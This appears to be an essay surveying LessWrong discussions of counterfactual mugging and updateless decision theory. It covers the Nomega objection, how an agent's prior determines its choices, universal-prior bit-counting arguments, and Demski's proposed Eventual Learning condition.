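A participant in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, whom another participant calls Paul (probably the AI researcher Paul Christiano), claimed that muggers are more likely than anti-muggers. The other participant thought it hardly mattered whether Paul was right, because a thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory and whoever sets it may leave out rival predictors. On this account, the puzzle makes Omega trustworthy so that the person believes its description of the game and ignores other possibilities. If the universal prior gave anti-muggers more weight, the participant wrote, "we'd just need to change the thought experiment".

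The person who started the discussion replied with a dilemma that also appears in the comments on Nesov's post. An agent that updates on Omega's appearance should also update on the coin and keep its $100. If it updates on neither, it can't use Omega's honesty to exclude the rivals from its calculation, because it has no reason to believe Omega until they have met.

The stipulation works for a narrow enough agent. The participant who defended it gave the example of a chess program that has to beat one fixed opponent and has no use for the idea of a physical world. An agent that cared only about Nesov's two worlds would be narrow in the same way. The dilemma is a problem for agents that start with a broad prior and meet Omega later. The person who posed it added that we don't know nearly enough to tell which policy UDT would choose for a given prior, and so doubted that the theory was much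 use.

### Winwonce's table

In November 2020 a LessWrong user called winwonce brought Nomega back, now without the hyphen, as a way of defending UDT. Winwonce had changed sides on the mugging many times. MBlume's argument was persuasive, but giving Omega $100 for no real gain didn't look like winning. People who feel this way usually conclude that UDT is wrong. Winwonce hoped to keep both the theory and the money by showing that UDT doesn't recommend paying:

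| World | Probability | Pay Omega | Refuse Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.50 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

These sums are for Caspian's box with 50% written on it. Winwonce has no box, and the 0.50 is an assumption that the two beings are equally likely before anyone has met either. Someone who crosses out the third row because Omega has appeared would also have to cross out the first row once tails is announced, which leads back to the dilemma.

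Winwonce acknowledged that Omega seems somehow more real than Nomega, without being able to say why, and that the whole business was "starting to smell a lot like Pascal's Wager". Another weakness was that the argument might also work against paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where winwonce was fairly sure that one should pay. In that problem, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

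Winwonce's worry was justified. Suppose this Omega has a probability of one half, and so does a Nomega that pays $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 0.5 × $9,900 = $4,950, and refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. The method therefore recommends refusing an offer that makes everyone who accepts it richer, because of a Nomega that doesn't exist.

### "This proves too much"

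Nesov's complaint was roughly that if anyone may add a Nomega to a thought experiment, they can get whatever conclusion they like from an agent that cares about counterfactual worlds. For example, if a being in the third row gives $50,000 to people committed to paying Omega, then paying is worth $27,475 and refusing is worth nothing. Other beings could reward either cooperation or betrayal in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Nesov concluded that it was reasonable not to allow such beings.

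The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a later LessWrong post, defends functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, against a predictor called Omicron. Omicron gives $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes from Omega, so followers of CDT leave with $1,001,000 and followers of FDT with $1,000. The post responds by giving equal weight to a predictor that does the reverse, so that the two cancel like the mirror images of June 2010.

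In the comments, a defender of FDT showed how much depends on those weights. The example was a tiny Newcomb's problem, with stakes of $1 and $1,000, and an Omicron that offers a billion dollars to people who would take both boxes in it. If an FDT agent cares equally about the two scenarios, it takes both boxes in the tiny problem. The defender accepted that the tiny problem then has no answer until someone settles which problems are "in play" and how much each one counts.

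So Nesov was right that the difficulty isn't limited to counterfactual mugging. But an argument proves too much only if some of its conclusions are false, and an updateless agent's answer to one problem does depend on the other problems in its prior.

Winwonce argued that the mugging is a special case. On this view, taking account of a random god in Newcomb's problem amounts to making Pascal's wager, so one ignores the god. In the mugging, committing to pay is itself the wager, so one should not commit. Nesov replied that expected utility gives no special standing to the status quo, so an agent should choose not to commit only if that option has the higher expected value. Winwonce accepted this. Nesov's point doesn't undermine the table, where refusing has the higher expected value without any special standing for the status quo.

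In 2010 Nesov had treated the absence of Nomegas as one of the puzzle's terms. Now Nesov said that nobody had ruled them out, explicitly or otherwise, but that we should, because no calculation is possible if arbitrary Nomegas may appear. On a closer look, the ban seemed unnecessary, since the incentives of unspecified Nomegas point in every direction and almost certainly cancel out. The hard part was to keep Omega's incentives from cancelling out too, because an agent that hasn't yet heard of any particular game sees Omega as one more being with peculiar incentives.

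Nesov's solution was to have the agent choose as if it knew the rules of Omega's game but not how the coin landed, a state of knowledge it never occupies. Nesov gave "no reason" for forgetting the coin but remembering the game, except that this produces a problem one can solve. By the same method, the agent should refuse to pay when it knows that a Nomega is operating.

This answer is candid but doesn't escape the dilemma. A person who sets puzzles can reasonably prefer a tractable one, and an agent with little time to think may have no alternative, but neither fact makes paying the more profitable policy. Refusing only where a Nomega is known to operate also doesn't collect the prize in winwonce's third row, because that Nomega checks what people would do if they faced Omega and knew of no Nomega, and Nesov's agent would pay in that case.

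### How much depends on the prior

Another commenter, probably Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, thought winwonce was essentially right. UDT "might behave in just about any way" depending on its prior, so asking what it does in a given problem is different in kind from asking what CDT does. The commenter still thought it most useful to discuss UDT as if nothing else in the prior interfered, as long as people remember that this is an assumption.

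The commenter also noticed that interference becomes more likely as the problem becomes less likely. By the odds rule, a Nomega with the same prize changes the answer only if it is at least about half as likely as Omega. If Omega's game has a probability of 10%, Nomega needs a probability of about 5%, which would be hard to overlook. If the game has a probability of one in a billion, Nomega needs only about one in two billion, and a broad prior can include a great many possibilities that unlikely.

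Nesov replied that CDT depends on its prior too, and that people are used to leaving irrelevant things out of it, such as the chance that a refrigerator will fall from the sky onto an experiment's apparatus. The equivalent for UDT is a funding agency that will pay for the experiment only if the results look acceptable, when the agents inside the experiment know this and behave accordingly. Nesov would leave both possibilities out of the model, even though they could happen.

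Demski (2024) returned to the problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Suppose an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. UDT will then refuse to pay Omega on Earth if the lizards offer more than Omega does. Agents need broad priors to learn, but a broad prior includes many strange worlds, and the rewards in those worlds may determine what an updateless agent does.

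A reader of the essay asked, much as Nesov had, whether this was any worse for UDT than for other theories. An ordinary Bayesian agent might have a high prior for a God who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and it would then avoid apples all its life.

The comparison is fair for gods who leave no evidence, but less convincing for falling refrigerators. A follower of CDT can look up, see a clear sky and stop worrying, and can forget about Nomega after learning that it is in Omega's world. An updateless agent can't, as the 2010 test with Upsilon showed. A bad prior does lasting harm to an ordinary agent only where evidence can't correct it, but it can do lasting harm to an agent using UDT wherever someone in one world rewards what people would do in another.

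### Acting as if one had updated

The user interstice argued that UDT can take account of Omega's arrival without formally updating. Suppose an agent expects to find a red button, a green button, and a sign offering $5 for pressing one of them, with a 75% chance that the sign names red and a 25% chance that it names green. The agent finds that the sign names green. It still gives the red-sign world three times the weight of the green-sign world, but it presses green because what it does in front of the green sign has no effect on the red-sign world. Similarly, interstice argued, an agent that has met Omega has a lot of influence over what Omega does and none over worlds with Nomega.

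The button example is correct, but the analogy leaves out what makes Nomega a problem. As winwonce replied, a single decision, whether to pay if Omega appears and the coin lands tails, affects all three rows of the table. The buttons would have a Nomega if someone in the red-sign world paid an extra $5 to people who would press red on seeing the green sign. Obeying the signs would then be worth $5 on average, and always pressing red would be worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, so an updateless agent who sees the green sign presses red and gets nothing.

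*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives a better reason to update on Omega but not on the coin. It returns to the idea that the person being asked may be a simulation. A simulated person hears "tails" even when the coin landed heads, so hearing "tails" isn't evidence of how the coin landed. An agent that follows the evidence in the ordinary way could therefore learn that it is in Omega's game and still ignore the announcement about the coin.

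But Nomega has to predict the same conversation. If it also uses simulations, someone in Nomega's world meets a simulated Omega and hears "tails". Each of winwonce's three worlds then contains one such conversation, so taking part in one doesn't change their probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Refusing is still worth more to a person who cares about whoever is outside the simulation. The appeal to simulation works only if Omega simulates people and Nomega predicts them by some other means.

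### Counting the bits

interstice's other argument, about the prior itself, is the most serious attempt in the thread to show that Omega is likelier than Nomega. interstice treats closeness to the universal prior as a rough test of whether a prior is reasonable. Suppose describing either being takes 1,000 bits, so each starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Nomega could be interested in any world, and specifying that it is simulating the one with Omega takes another 1,000 bits. A Nomega that simulates Omega's world therefore has a weight of only 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

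Winwonce objected that Nomega need not simulate anyone, since one can often predict what a program will do without running it. In reply, interstice said that "simulating" meant any reasoning about how the agent would behave in Omega's world. Nomega's description has to include that world however Nomega makes its prediction, so it must be longer than Omega's. This time interstice suggested 100 extra bits, which would make Nomega 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

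Some extra length is plausible, because Nomega's rule has to mention Omega's game. But 1,000 bits seems like too many, because both descriptions need a perfect predictor, a person and some money, and a short program would describe these only once.

Nobody in the thread calculated how much longer Nomega's description must be than Omega's for paying to be better, but the odds rule gives the answer. If Nomega's description is k bits longer, Nomega is 2ᵏ times less likely than Omega. With prizes of $10,000 each, paying is better when 4,950 × 2ᵏ is more than 10,000, so k must be above about 1.01. If interstice is right that Nomega's description is longer, a difference of slightly more than one bit is enough.

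The same calculation shows where the argument fails, because nothing obliges Nomega to offer $10,000. Refusing is better whenever Nomega's prize is above $4,950 × 2ᵏ:

| Extra bits in Nomega's description | Prize above which refusing is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 |
| 10 | about $5.1 million |
| 20 | about $5.2 billion |
| 100 | about $6.3 × 10³³ |

A prize could exceed even the last figure, because a very large number can have a very short description. "Two to the power of 180" describes a number with 55 digits. Suppose that specifying such a prize adds another 50 bits to interstice's 100. The threshold rises to about $2¹⁶², but a prize of $2¹⁸⁰ is still more than 200,000 times the threshold. Adding one more bit to the exponent halves the weight of Nomega's world but can roughly square the prize, so no fixed number of extra bits is enough to protect the case for paying.

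A defender could answer by proposing a second predictor that gives the same enormous sum to people who would pay Omega. Its description should be about as long as this Nomega's, since only the words "pay" and "refuse" are swapped. However, the universal prior measures length in a particular programming language, and the choice of language could make either description slightly shorter. A one-bit difference would make one predictor twice as likely as the other, and with prizes this large, that would determine whether to pay Omega, whatever Omega offered.

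Bounded utility would limit the problem. If the agent valued no prize above $1 billion on the scale used here, 18 extra bits would be enough to outweigh any single Nomega. The agent might still have to deal with many Nomegas at once, and someone would have to choose the bound.

### Whose prior?

All these calculations need a prior, and the problem doesn't supply one. CDT can use what the agent believes at the moment of choice. So can evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it was going to perform. Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* counts the need for a separate prior as a drawback of UDT, and leaves open what that prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should already contain.

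According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), whether to pay Omega depends on why someone became updateless. People who make a general commitment to being updateless because they expect to benefit from it should use the beliefs they had when they committed. Someone who committed after reading about both Omega and Nomega, and then met Omega, would decide based on how likely each predictor had seemed at the time of the commitment. But this reasoning gives no reason to pay if someone is "born into" the problem and meets Omega before committing to anything.

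People who are updateless because they care about what happens in counterfactual worlds can pay even then, if they think the heads-world is likely enough to exist. It is hard to see how they could care about that world but not Nomega's, unless they had a reason to think Nomega's was less likely or less important.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) rejects the whole approach and sides with those who would refuse to pay unless they had already committed to it, on the grounds that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. This reason for refusing doesn't depend on Nomega.

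Demski imagines a version of the mugging in which Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. UDT pays forever, since its prior probability of heads never changes. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and proposes a condition called Eventual Learning as a compromise. An agent that satisfies it eventually updates its prior on every observation, but may take a long time to do so. It therefore stops paying at some point if Omega keeps relying on one old toss. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, an agent that learns slowly enough can keep paying, because the latest result is always too recent to have entered its prior.

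This offers a way to resolve the dilemma for an agent who has dealt with Omega for years. Such an agent could have updated on living in Omega's world but not yet on this week's coin, so its calculation would exclude Nomega and still include the possibility of heads. This doesn't help the person in Nesov's story, who learns about Omega and that the coin landed tails in the same conversation.

Demski also imagines a critic objecting that an updateless agent gives up money in one world only when it has a good reason, namely a larger expected gain elsewhere, and that Eventual Learning would make it ignore that reason. Demski replies that a reason supplied by the prior is only as good as the prior, and people aren't certain which prior they endorse. Suppose we wanted an AI to use the human prior and had narrowed it down to two candidates, one of them so bad that giving the two equal weight would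 end in catastrophe. We would want the AI to find out which was correct and then stop giving weight to the other. Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a definite requirement of rationality, and leaves open whether a prior can be rich enough to learn from while avoiding worlds like the lizards'.
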